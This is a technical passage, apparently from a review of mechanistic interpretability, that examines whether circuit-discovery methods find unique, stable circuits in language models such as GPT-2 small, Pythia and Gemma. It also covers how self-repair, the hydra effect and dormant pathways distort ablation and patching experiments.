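Sun tested the language model Gemma-2-2b on adding two numbers, each with one to eight digits, which gave 64 versions of the task. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the soft circuits fell into about five groups. For example, one group was for problems with equally long numbers, and another was for problems where the first number was longer. At a threshold of 0.4, all the circuits fell into one group, so the model seems to have some common machinery for addition.

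Since a + b equals b + a, a model with a general procedure for addition should be equally accurate when the numbers are swapped. Gemma-2-2b was more accurate when the longer number came first, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. Its accuracy also fell sharply between some neighbouring versions of the task whose circuits belonged to different groups, such as six-digit plus six-digit and six-digit plus seven-digit problems. Sun reports related results for Boolean expressions and questions about sports and finds that asking a model to reason step by step can make its circuits more stable.

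Stability and accuracy may be correlated because unstable circuits cause failures to generalise, as Sun suggests, but low accuracy could also make circuits unstable. When a model often gets a problem wrong, ablating an edge may have only small, erratic effects on its performance, making the ranking of edges unreliable even if the model uses the same procedure. Testing whether circuits from one group work on problems from another would help decide between these explanations. The copying experiments also show that large differences in selected edges need not produce large differences in accuracy, so an unstable circuit does not prove that the model fails to generalise, though it is a reason to check.

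### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove the instability. They repeatedly delete random examples from a dataset, run a circuit search on the rest, and record which components or edges it selects. They keep an edge if it appears in more than a proportion τ of the circuits and exclude it if it is absent from more than that proportion. Otherwise they make no decision about the edge and leave it out of the final circuit.

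This allows them to guarantee that small edits to the dataset will not reverse a decision. In their standard setting for image models, they delete each example with probability 0.6 and set τ to 0.95. Suppose someone replaces one example. In 60 per cent of the random subsets, that example is missing anyway, so the replacement can affect at most 40 per cent of the searches. A component selected in more than 95 per cent of searches before the edit must still appear in more than 55 per cent afterwards. In general, if p is the deletion probability, the guarantee covers

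r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

insertions, deletions or replacements, which is one in this setting. Because Anani and colleagues estimate the proportions from 1,000 random subsets, the guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. The argument ensures that the component keeps a majority, although it might fall short of the 95 per cent needed to certify it again. With larger datasets and more deletion, they obtained guarantees for up to 59 edits.

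Certified circuits were also smaller. On IOI in GPT-2 small, ordinary EAP-IG needed 30 per cent of the edges to reach full accuracy, while the certified version needed 12.9 per cent. On Greater-Than, the figures were 4 and 1 per cent. The certified circuits also did at least as well as the ordinary ones on prompts from a different distribution, which suggests that many of the unstable edges were unnecessary.

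The gains for image models are larger but harder to interpret. On a set of difficult photographs, the full model recognised 7 per cent of the objects, ordinary circuits 60 per cent and certified circuits 94 per cent. Anani and colleagues built a separate circuit for each type of object and measured its accuracy only on pictures of that object, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every picture would score perfectly on crocodiles. Circuits that are so much more accurate than the model also do not reproduce its behaviour, so these scores are not evidence of faithfulness.

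Requiring near-unanimous agreement can also remove edges that a circuit needs. If two edges can replace each other and a search selects each about half the time, certification will leave out both. The strict core in Pythia-1.4b lost most of its accuracy, which shows how much harm this could do with a method like ACDC. It was evidently less of a problem for EAP-IG on GPT-2's tasks, where the certified circuits remained accurate.

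A guarantee against a few edits to a dataset also doesn't cover a change in the kind of input. If every IOI prompt in a large dataset puts the recipient's name first, most will still have that order after a handful are replaced. A circuit could pass certification on that dataset and still omit the signals that GPT-2 small uses when the recipient's name comes second.

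## Several different circuits for one behaviour

When researchers change the prompts or the ablation and find a different circuit, the change may explain the difference. That can't be the explanation when two different circuits pass with the same prompts, ablation and measure of success. Researchers can't check every possible circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small, but they can in a very small network.

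### Counting every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks to compute logic functions and then enumerated the explanations that met the field's standards. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

They first tested every subgraph that connects the inputs to the output, with the rest of the network removed. Of these, 85 gave the right answer on every test input. They then tried to read each of these circuits as a diagram of logic gates by assigning each neuron a gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. The circuits had 536 consistent readings each on average, or 45,543 in total.

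Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. A program can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and the intermediate steps differ. The researchers searched for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps of two XOR algorithms. A group matched a step if swapping the group's activations between inputs changed the network's output exactly as swapping the step's values would change the algorithm's output. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

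The first count is easier to dismiss than the second. It includes every subgraph that works, so two circuits that differ by one harmless connection count separately. The test for a circuit also checked only final answers. The 159 matches had passed interventions on the intermediate steps, yet they still implied different algorithms for the same network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit counts are undercounts, because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match for an algorithm.

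When Méloux and colleagues trained the same small network to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell significantly with each added function, up to four. They had expected this, reasoning that a network computing more functions can devote less of its structure to each.

They could not enumerate circuits in much larger networks, but they found that the problem can persist as networks grow. They trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and examined only its last few layers, which were narrow enough to search. Those layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

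Stricter tests can rule out some candidate circuits. In *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post about another toy network, several candidates scored perfectly on tests of whether the circuit was sufficient and necessary for the behaviour. Two further tests measured whether the rest of the network could produce the behaviour without the circuit, and whether the circuit depended on the rest of the network. One set of neurons scored best on both, but several ways of wiring those neurons together tied on every score.

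### Penalising a search for repeating itself

In a language model, researchers can still look for pairs of circuits that should not exist if the circuit is unique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* did this with DiscoGP, a method that learns an edge mask by gradient descent and sets every edge outside the circuit to zero. After one search had produced a circuit, a second search paid a penalty for reusing its edges. The second search minimised

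L = L(fidelity) + λ₁L(sparsity) + λ₂L(completeness) + λ₃L(overlap).

The first term is low when the circuit gives the right answers, the second when it has few edges, and the third when the model can't do the task without it. The overlap term is

L(overlap) = (1/|E|) × the sum of σ(lₑ) over all edges e in the earlier circuit,

where |E| is the number of edges in the model and σ(lₑ) is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how strongly the search currently favours edge e.

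On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the penalised search produced two circuits, A and B, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 0.041). Without the penalty, two searches from different random starting values produced circuits with an index of 0.185. On eight other datasets, mostly tests of grammar, penalised searches found pairs of circuits with at least 91 per cent accuracy and indices between 0.05 and 0.11.

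The paper describes this overlap as close to chance, but two random sets with as many edges as A and B would share about 46, so 96 is roughly double the chance level. The circuits also share 64 per cent of the components that appear in either. Chance alone would give about 54 per cent, because each circuit contains about 70 per cent of all components.

Removing a circuit revealed a more serious difficulty. When the researchers removed A's edges, the model's accuracy fell to 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges remained and B was supposed to be able to do the task. Either the 96 shared edges are vital to both circuits, or the 30,000 other edges, which are switched off when B runs alone, interfere with B. In both cases, A and B are not independent mechanisms that can each take over from the other. The paper says that such circuits are "already present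 and active during standard model operation", but the experiment shows only that each works when the rest of the model is switched off.

The researchers then repeated the search 20 times. The table compares the results with those of two other methods on the same task.

| Method | What changed between runs | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
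| DiscoGP | Random starting values | 987 | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
| DiscoGP with overlap penalty | Starting values and penalty | 929 | 11 | 7,382 | 99.6% |
| ACDC, resample ablation | Order of heads | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |
| ACDC, zero ablation | Order of heads | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |
| Edge Pruning, scored on the right name | Random seed | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |
| Edge Pruning, scored on all words | Random seed | 499 | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |

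The penalised circuits all share only 11 edges, but 20 random circuits of the same size would almost certainly share none. The penalised searches used 7,382 different edges in total, whereas random circuits would have used about 14,300. DiscoGP therefore kept returning to one part of the model even when penalised for doing so. The results show that more than one set of edges can produce the behaviour, at least by the paper's tests of accuracy, but that the choice of edges is not arbitrary.

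### The order of the search and the question asked

The heads in a layer work in parallel, so no order in which ACDC tests them is more correct than another. When the order was varied, the circuits found with resample ablation all shared 174 edges, about half of an average circuit. Those found with zero ablation all shared 302 edges, but that was only 14 per cent of an average circuit. Test order therefore changed the circuits far more under zero ablation. The choice of intervention affects how unique a circuit appears to be, as well as which circuit ACDC finds.

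Uniqueness also depends on how much of the model's output the circuit has to reproduce. Edge Pruning normally compares the circuit's probabilities with the model's across the whole vocabulary. The least similar pair of IOI circuits found this way had a Jaccard index of 0.340. When the researchers rewarded the search only for choosing the right name, the lowest index was 0.064. On a second task, completing the documentation of a Python function, the lowest indices were 0.344 and 0.109. Comparing the whole vocabulary also produced larger circuits, but size does not explain the difference, because random IOI circuits of either size would have an index below 0.01.

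*All Circuits Lead to Rome* interprets the higher figure as a misleading appearance of stability, because the broader score makes the search keep edges that serve the model's general output rather than the task. But two circuits that both give "Mary" a higher probability than "John" can assign very different probabilities to "the" or "her", and a score that covers those words will reject circuits that the narrower one accepts. The broader score is the better test if the aim is to explain how GPT-2 small produces its output, and not just to show some way of choosing between two names. It narrowed the range of circuits considerably, although an index of 0.340 means they still differ a lot.

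### The subset-sum argument

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also gives a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, and four edges add 1, 2, 3 and 4. A circuit made of the edges that add 1 and 4 gives a total of 5, and so does one made of the edges that add 2 and 3, though the two circuits share no edges. With thousands of edges, such coincidences are hard to avoid.

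The proof turns this into a counting argument. It gives each edge a list of D numbers, one for its effect on each output of interest on each prompt, and assumes that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' lists. If no number is larger than B in size, every entry in the sum for a circuit of s edges lies between −sB and sB. Rounding each entry to a multiple of δ sorts the circuits into at most

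K = (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

bins. If there are more circuits of s edges than bins, at least two circuits must share a bin, so their outputs differ by at most δ on every prompt. If the average bin holds enough circuits, some pair in the same bin must also have little overlap. Finally, a small change in the logits does not alter the model's answer as long as the model prefers that answer by a wide enough margin.

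The guarantee is severely limited because the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof counts one edge for each attention head and MLP block, which gives 156 edges in GPT-2 small and at most about 6 × 10⁴⁵ circuits of any one size. Suppose each entry could take only ten distinguishable values. If only the logit difference matters, 46 prompts would create more bins than circuits, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The finer graph of 32,491 edges allows about 10¹⁹³⁷ circuits of 1,000 edges, which would extend the guarantee to roughly 1,900 prompts. But if the circuits had to match the logits of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, the guarantee would fail at the first prompt.

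The counting step shows only that two circuits resemble each other, which they could do by failing in the same way. The theorem assumes that they also resemble the full model and that the effects of edges are additive. The second assumption is doubtful when a circuit leaves out 97 per cent of the edges. EAP's gradient estimates rely on a similar approximation and are sometimes inaccurate.

So the proof does not establish that GPT-2 small has many faithful IOI circuits, but it helps explain when to expect them. When a model has many edges and its output has to meet few requirements, more circuits can meet them by coincidence, and each added requirement rules some out. This fits the XOR results, where wider networks had more explanations and networks that computed more functions had fewer. It also fits the Edge Pruning results, where the circuits agreed more when the search had to match the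 model's output for every word.

### A circuit with three edges

The smallest of the IOI circuits makes it possible to see in detail what such a search can produce. Taking only the edges shared by many circuits left a core of 11, which by itself chose the right name more than 90 per cent of the time. An exhaustive search of that core then found three edges with an accuracy of 86.7 per cent. They form a single path:

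input → MLP block 0 → value input of head 10.7 → output

To find out whether the model depends on these edges, the researchers removed them from the otherwise complete model.

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The paper concludes that no single edge is indispensable. The losses from removing one edge must have been measured with every other edge in the model active, as described alongside the figures. The paper's text instead describes them as results from within the three-edge circuit, which cannot be right because those edges form a single path, and cutting it anywhere would leave the output with no information about the prompt.

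The model behaves as if it needed any two of the three edges. The figures do not fit a simple chain from input to output, in which removing one edge would do as much damage as removing all three. At least part of the circuit matters, though, since removing two edges lowers performance by 68 percentage points.

This result is hard to explain. Once the edge from head 10.7 to the output is removed, the head can affect the answer only through the MLP block in its own layer and through layer 11. Yet also removing the edge into its value lowers accuracy from 99.8 to 31.6 per cent. That is far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the damaged model still distinguishes between the names but usually favours the wrong one. The paper does not explain the pattern, and it would be wise to repeat the measurement before drawing strong conclusions from it.

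### How the three edges may work

Head 10.7 is surprising to find in the smallest circuit, because it is one of the negative name movers, which lower the logit of the correct name in the intact model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Copy Suppression*. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it lowers the logit of "love". They estimate that this behaviour accounts for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on ordinary web text.

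Part of their evidence comes from the weights along the same path as the three-edge circuit. They followed each word in the vocabulary through MLP block 0 and the head's value and output weights to the logits. For 84.7 per cent of words, the word itself was among the ten whose logits fell the most. So when the head attends to "John", it makes "John" less likely.

The three-edge circuit has no edge into the head's query or key, which determine where it attends. With those inputs set to zero, the query and key are the same at every position, so the head should attend equally to every token in the prompt. It would then suppress each word once per occurrence. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it would suppress "Mary" once and "John" twice, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit.

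This explanation is an inference from the circuit's wiring and McDougall and colleagues' analysis of the weights, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* does not propose it. But it would explain why three edges can handle both orders of the names, and why they make some mistakes. Suppose each occurrence of a name lowers its logit by an amount u, which differs between names. Ignoring the effects of the other words, the circuit is right whenever

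2u(John) > u(Mary).

It should fail when the head suppresses the correct name more than twice as strongly as the repeated one. If the explanation is right, the errors will cluster on particular pairs of names, which would be easy to check. The explanation does not account for why removing two of the edges from the full model does so much damage.

The intact model probably does not use this computation. On an IOI prompt, earlier layers already favour "Mary", the right answer, by the time head 10.7 acts, so the head attends mainly to "Mary" and suppresses it. Cutting off the head's query and key would make it produce the right answer instead. Training produced the weights that suppress names, but the model would count how often each name occurs only because of the ablation.

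The paper's evidence that the model can do without the three edges is open to a similar doubt. When the researchers barred all three from the search, they could not find a circuit with more than 80 per cent accuracy on the usual mixture of prompts. They succeeded only when they searched separately on prompts with each name order. But if every prompt has the same order, the right answer is always the first name, or always the second. A circuit can then pick the right name by its position, without detecting which name occurs twice, so these circuits may solve an easier problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from one variant of a task, including variants of IOI, often fail on another. It takes this as evidence that the model uses different mechanisms, but some of the failures could come from circuits that rely on something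 that stays constant in their own variant.

### Does the search find circuits or build them?

The three-edge circuit suggests a general objection to these results, which is that a search may build a circuit that can do the task instead of finding one that the model uses. Learning a mask is itself a kind of training, in which gradient descent adjusts tens of thousands of numbers until the answers are right. Zero ablation gives the search extra freedom, because it puts components into states that they never enter when the whole model runs. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) describes methods that extract well-performing subnetworks even from untrained networks with random weights.

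Choosing the smallest circuit does not guard against artefacts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* notes that some benchmarks reward circuits for doing a task with as few components as possible. By that standard, the three-edge circuit scores better than those with hundreds of edges, although it shows the clearest signs of being an artefact. Méloux and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their tiny networks, where sparsity could not narrow the explanations to one. They ask why anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it has one more node.

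Mask searches can, however, find circuits that already exist in a model. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* recovered exactly the right circuits in two transformers compiled from known programs. But a compiled model contains little apart from its program, so a search has far fewer components from which to build an alternative circuit than it would in a pretrained language model.

Zero ablation does not account for all the disagreement either. Edge Pruning used resample ablation, and some of its circuits still overlapped very little when the search was rewarded only for the right name. ACDC does not train a mask, yet about half of an average circuit changed when the order of the heads did. The objection is strongest against searches that combine a learned mask, zero ablation and a score based only on the right answer, as the search behind the three-edge circuit did. Running that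 search on an untrained copy of GPT-2 small would show how much it can build without help from the model's training.

### When every algorithm fits

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show what can happen when a search is unrestricted. They studied the kind of causal abstraction test that Méloux and colleagues used to match algorithms to neurons. In larger networks, a step of an algorithm may correspond to a pattern across many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. They then swap some of these coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into activations, and check whether the network gives the answer the algorithm would give after the same swap.

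Researchers usually restrict the map to linear functions. Sutter and colleagues proved that if it can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves the task, under four further conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output.
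- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

This is because an activation that identifies the input contains all the information needed to compute the algorithm's answer. A sufficiently complex map can compute that answer in place of the network and then output an activation that makes the network produce it.

They showed experimentally that such maps can be learned. They trained a small neural network as the map and used it to look for an IOI algorithm in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded the order of the names. It fitted models of every size perfectly before training, when their weights were still random. It also fitted the two smallest models after training, though less well, and neither of them ever learned the task.

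Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the largest model, their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But the scores were sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that a linear map can also learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues say they find the linear results intuitively convincing but cannot formally justify preferring linear maps. Testing on new data is another safeguard. When they trained the more complex map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored poorly.

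The theorem does not apply directly to circuits, because a mask can only keep or remove connections and is much less flexible than an arbitrary map. Nobody has proved that every network contains a subgraph for every task. But the same reasoning applies to a lesser degree. If a search is flexible enough to succeed on a network that cannot do the task, its success on a trained network is weak evidence about how that network works.

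### The set of circuits as the fixed fact

Even if many of these circuits are artefacts, some of the disagreement will probably remain, which would refute the fixed-structure view as stated earlier. A defender could reply that the fixed object is a set of circuits rather than a single circuit. Once researchers specify the prompts, the ablation, the required accuracy and the maximum size, the model's weights determine which subgraphs pass. Those subgraphs form an equivalence class. Repeating the search can change which circuit is chosen from the class, but not the class itself.

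Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret their own results this way, comparing the edges that appear in only some circuits to spandrels, biologists' term for features that arise as by-products rather than adaptations. Changing ACDC's threshold by one step in either direction made their circuits two to three times larger or smaller, but changed the share of the benefit that transferred between word-frequency bands by no more than 5.5 percentage points.

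Their evidence that the circuits are interchangeable is better than the evidence for circuits A and B in GPT-2 small, because they also tested each circuit on inputs unlike those used to find it. The evidence for A and B is mainly that both produce the right name on ordinary IOI prompts. Two circuits can do that and still respond differently to a third name or an extra sentence, so a slightly wider test could put them in different classes.

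Joshi and colleagues say that evidence identifies a quantity up to an equivalence class if the quantity has the same value for every member of the class and a different value for other classes. For example, if the sentiment and topic of a set of texts always change together, a method may recover their combination but cannot recover the two separately. For circuits, this means researchers can attribute to the model whatever is true of every circuit that passes their tests. If only some of these circuits contain a certain edge, researchers cannot claim that the model's mechanism runs through that edge.

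Researchers may not need to find a member of a class to compare classes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that detects whether two models share an interpretation without first interpreting either one. The algorithm compares models rather than circuits within one model, and the paper demonstrates it on toy and pretrained language models.

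Méloux and colleagues point out that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. For example, removing either A or B stops GPT-2 small from doing the IOI task, so someone who only wanted to disable the behaviour could remove either one. But A and B are still incompatible explanations of how the model chooses "Mary".

Treating the class as the fixed fact also weakens the fixed-structure view. The class depends on the interventions and the measure of success, as the difference between Edge Pruning's two scores shows, so it is fixed only once researchers have chosen both. It also explains little unless a short description covers its members, and "every subgraph that passes" only restates the test. A description of what the members do may work better than a list of the edges they all share. In GPT-2 small, the shared edges include the three-edge path,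 which probably works through a computation that the intact model doesn't perform. Pythia's copying circuits had different edges but shared the kinds of heads known to do copying.

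## When the model compensates for the intervention

An ablation experiment compares an intact model with one that is missing a component. The difference between them reflects both what that component did and any changes its absence causes in later components. If some of those changes make up for the loss, the experiment understates what the component did.

Suppose a model's logit difference on some prompt is 4. One head contributes 3, a second contributes nothing, and the rest of the model contributes 1. When a researcher ablates the first head, the second begins to contribute 2. The logit difference drops only to 3, so the first head's measured effect is 1, even though it contributed 3. Ablating the second head alone changes nothing, because it contributes nothing while the first is intact. A search that tests one component at a time will rank the first head too low and omit the second.

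Researchers call such compensation self-repair, but the same drop of 1 can occur in a model with no backup component. Suppose the first head again contributes 3 to the logit difference and the rest of the model also contributes 3, while the second head subtracts 2 in response to the first head's output. Ablating the first head also removes the subtraction, so the logit difference again falls from 4 to 3.

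| Ablated | Logit difference, second head is a backup | Logit difference, second head is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 |
| First head | 3 | 3 |
| Second head | 4 | 6 |
| Both heads | 1 | 3 |

Ablating the first head cannot tell a backup from a counterweight. Ablating the second head can, and so can ablating both.

### From backup heads to the hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found the first known case in GPT-2 small, where ablating all three name movers in the IOI circuit barely reduced the logit difference. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts. They compared each layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the logit of the predicted token while everything else stays fixed, with its total effect, which is how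 much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation can also break later layers that rely on the missing output.

When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more, which they called the hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which usually lower the predicted token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that GPT-2 learned to cope with missing heads because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But the Chinchilla model compensated even though it was trained without dropout.

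Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text, whereas earlier work had studied whole layers and narrow tasks. If a head's direct effect on the logit is 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2 after the head is ablated, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation".

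One cause they found involves no other head or MLP block. Before computing the logits, a model normalises its final vector, dividing it by a scale S that grows with the vector's length. A useful head often writes in the same direction as the rest of the model, so removing it shortens the vector. The model then divides by a smaller scale, S′, which enlarges everything that is left:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect.

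Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. How often the scale falls also depends on the type of ablation. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, zero ablation reduced the scale every time, mean ablation 98.75 per cent of the time and resample ablation 90.66 per cent.

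The other cause they found was a small number of neurons that compensate for the ablated head, and these neurons differ from text to text. For one head, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers in the IOI circuit, they attributed 39 per cent of the self-repair to the two negative name movers, which had less to suppress once the name movers stopped promoting "Mary". The backup heads compensated by a different mechanism.

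Rushing and Nanda thought that circuit discovery can still work despite self-repair. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial compensation will rarely hide an important one, although it can put components near the cut-off on the wrong side of it. This argument is reassuring for ordinary text, but much less so for a task like IOI, where compensation was nearly complete.

### Compensation without damage

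A study that looks for compensation only after an ablation cannot show whether the ablation triggered it or revealed a process that was already active in the intact model. Two papers from late 2026 also examined how components oppose each other in intact models.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (exactly opposite vectors would have −1). When they scaled one layer's output to between zero and twice its normal size before it reached the next layer, the reversal strengthened almost linearly with the scale. When they removed the output, the next layer could instead add a vector in the missing output's direction,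 partly replacing it.

This suggests that some self-repair is an extreme case of a relationship that also holds in normal runs. Patrawala and colleagues warn that removing a layer's whole output puts the model in an unnatural state, and that the replacement might have a separate cause. The pattern was also absent in two model families, including GPT-2, so it does not explain the IOI backup heads.

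Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested the idea on individual components. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters statements to judge as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. They set the core to a series of values and measured how much later components supported the right answer at each one. On their scale, a dose of 1 is the core's normal value on a prompt, −1 is its value on a matched statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. Within that range, a later component's contribution was close to a straight line:

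contribution = own + γ × dose.

The slope γ is fixed for each component, and "own" takes one value for true statements and another for false ones. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they contributed more to the right answer as the core's signal weakened.

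A component that stayed idle until the core failed would show a flat line and then a sudden rise. Ahmad and colleagues found no sudden rise, and concluded that ablation releases an opposition already present in the intact model. A negative slope alone does not prove this, because a component that contributes 0 at a dose of 1 and rises steadily to 2 at a dose of 0 would also have a negative slope, even though it opposes nothing in a normal run. Better evidence is that the counterweight they feature from each model pushed against the right answer when the model was intact.

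The dose scale also suggests why self-repair looks so noisy. Suppose the core's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner, so the halfway point is 4. Setting the activation to zero gives the true statement a dose of −4, which reverses the core's signal, and the false one a dose of 4, which exaggerates it. Later components will therefore respond to the same ablation in opposite ways on the two prompts.

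Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent. The two figures need not conflict, because removing a head tends to shorten the final vector, while moving the core to its value on another prompt may not.

They also found evidence of the relationship in the weights. Components whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output had steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. The alignment does not indicate whether a component will support or oppose the core. It also correlated about as strongly with a component's effect in the intact model as with its slope, so it may partly measure how important the component is in general.

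Ahmad and colleagues present their rule as the single explanation for self-repair, which goes beyond their evidence. They studied one task and chose components whose output weights promoted or suppressed words about truth. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes. We don't yet know whether the rule explains the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw on ordinary text.

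### Waking a dormant pathway

Self-repair can make an important component look unimportant. Some interventions cause the opposite error by making a component seem to carry information that the model does not normally take from it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen with subspace patching, which replaces an activation along one chosen direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

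Suppose an activation has two coordinates, x and y. It is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Later layers ignore x, so x is causally disconnected. They would respond to y, but y is 0 on both prompts, so it is dormant. Now a researcher patches from A into B along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2. The projection of A onto the diagonal is 1/√2 and that of B is −1/√2, so the patch adds √2 times the diagonal direction to B:

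(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The patch switches on y because the prompts differ in x. Patching the whole activation would instead turn (−1, 0) into (1, 0), which leaves y at 0 and the output unchanged. But if y pushes the output towards A's answer, the first patch appears to show where the model stores the difference between the prompts.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in GPT-2 small. Patching along it in one MLP layer changed the model's answers as if the layer encoded the names' positions, although the layer had a negligible role in Wang and colleagues' circuit. They also showed that a small edit to a layer's weights can activate a dormant pathway and so change a fact the model recalls, whether or not the layer stored that fact. But subspace patching can also find a direction the model does use. They found one for the names' positions and confirmed its role with further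 experiments on the mechanism. They argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to the problem than patching inside an MLP layer.

They acknowledge that the same mathematics could also describe a component with two directions that both affect the output but normally cancel, in which case the patch would disturb only one of them. They consider this unlikely because such pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate. Later evidence that layers oppose each other in normal runs makes cancellation seem less strange in general, but it concerns separate layers and components, not two directions inside one activation.

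In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion. They attribute the practical examples of illusions to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. The two sides therefore disagree about what should count as an illusion and how often real ones occur.

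Work since 2025 gives more evidence about how often dormant pathways occur. Grant and colleagues' small network contains another one, and activating it required no trained search. Distributed alignment search, the method Makelov and colleagues used, readily exploited the pathways that Liu and Chen planted. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found few successful patches that depended on unusual neuron activity. So a successful patch can be misleading, but dormant pathways do not seem to explain most successes in those models.

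### Songbirds and mice

Neuroscientists have encountered both kinds of error. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers suddenly silenced a song region in the brains of zebra finches, which immediately disrupted singing. Permanently destroying the region impaired singing only temporarily. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden loss also disturbs downstream circuits, so the immediate effect does not isolate what the region itself does.

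The finches show how an intervention can exaggerate a part's importance, much as zero ablation can when it deletes a constant that later layers rely on. The comparison is limited because a finch's brain has time to change after an injury, whereas a language model's weights stay fixed during these experiments and all its compensation happens within a single run. Removing a component and then continuing to train the model would be closer to the permanent lesion.

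The mouse experiment described earlier shows how a second intervention can answer a question the first leaves open. Each half of the motor cortex might have maintained the preparatory activity alone, the two might have held redundant copies, or they might have depended on each other. When researchers silenced one side, the activity recovered, so it did not depend on that side staying active without interruption. It failed to recover in time after they silenced both, which suggested that the halves were partly redundant modules that could restore each other.

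### Removing several parts at once

The equivalent test in a language model is to ablate one set of components and then see whether others have become more important. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned this into a search method. If S is the set already removed, the score for another component u is

score(u) = size of u's effect with S removed − size of u's effect with S present.

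The second measurement is essential. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone as an irrelevant component, so no score based only on those measurements in the intact model can distinguish the two.

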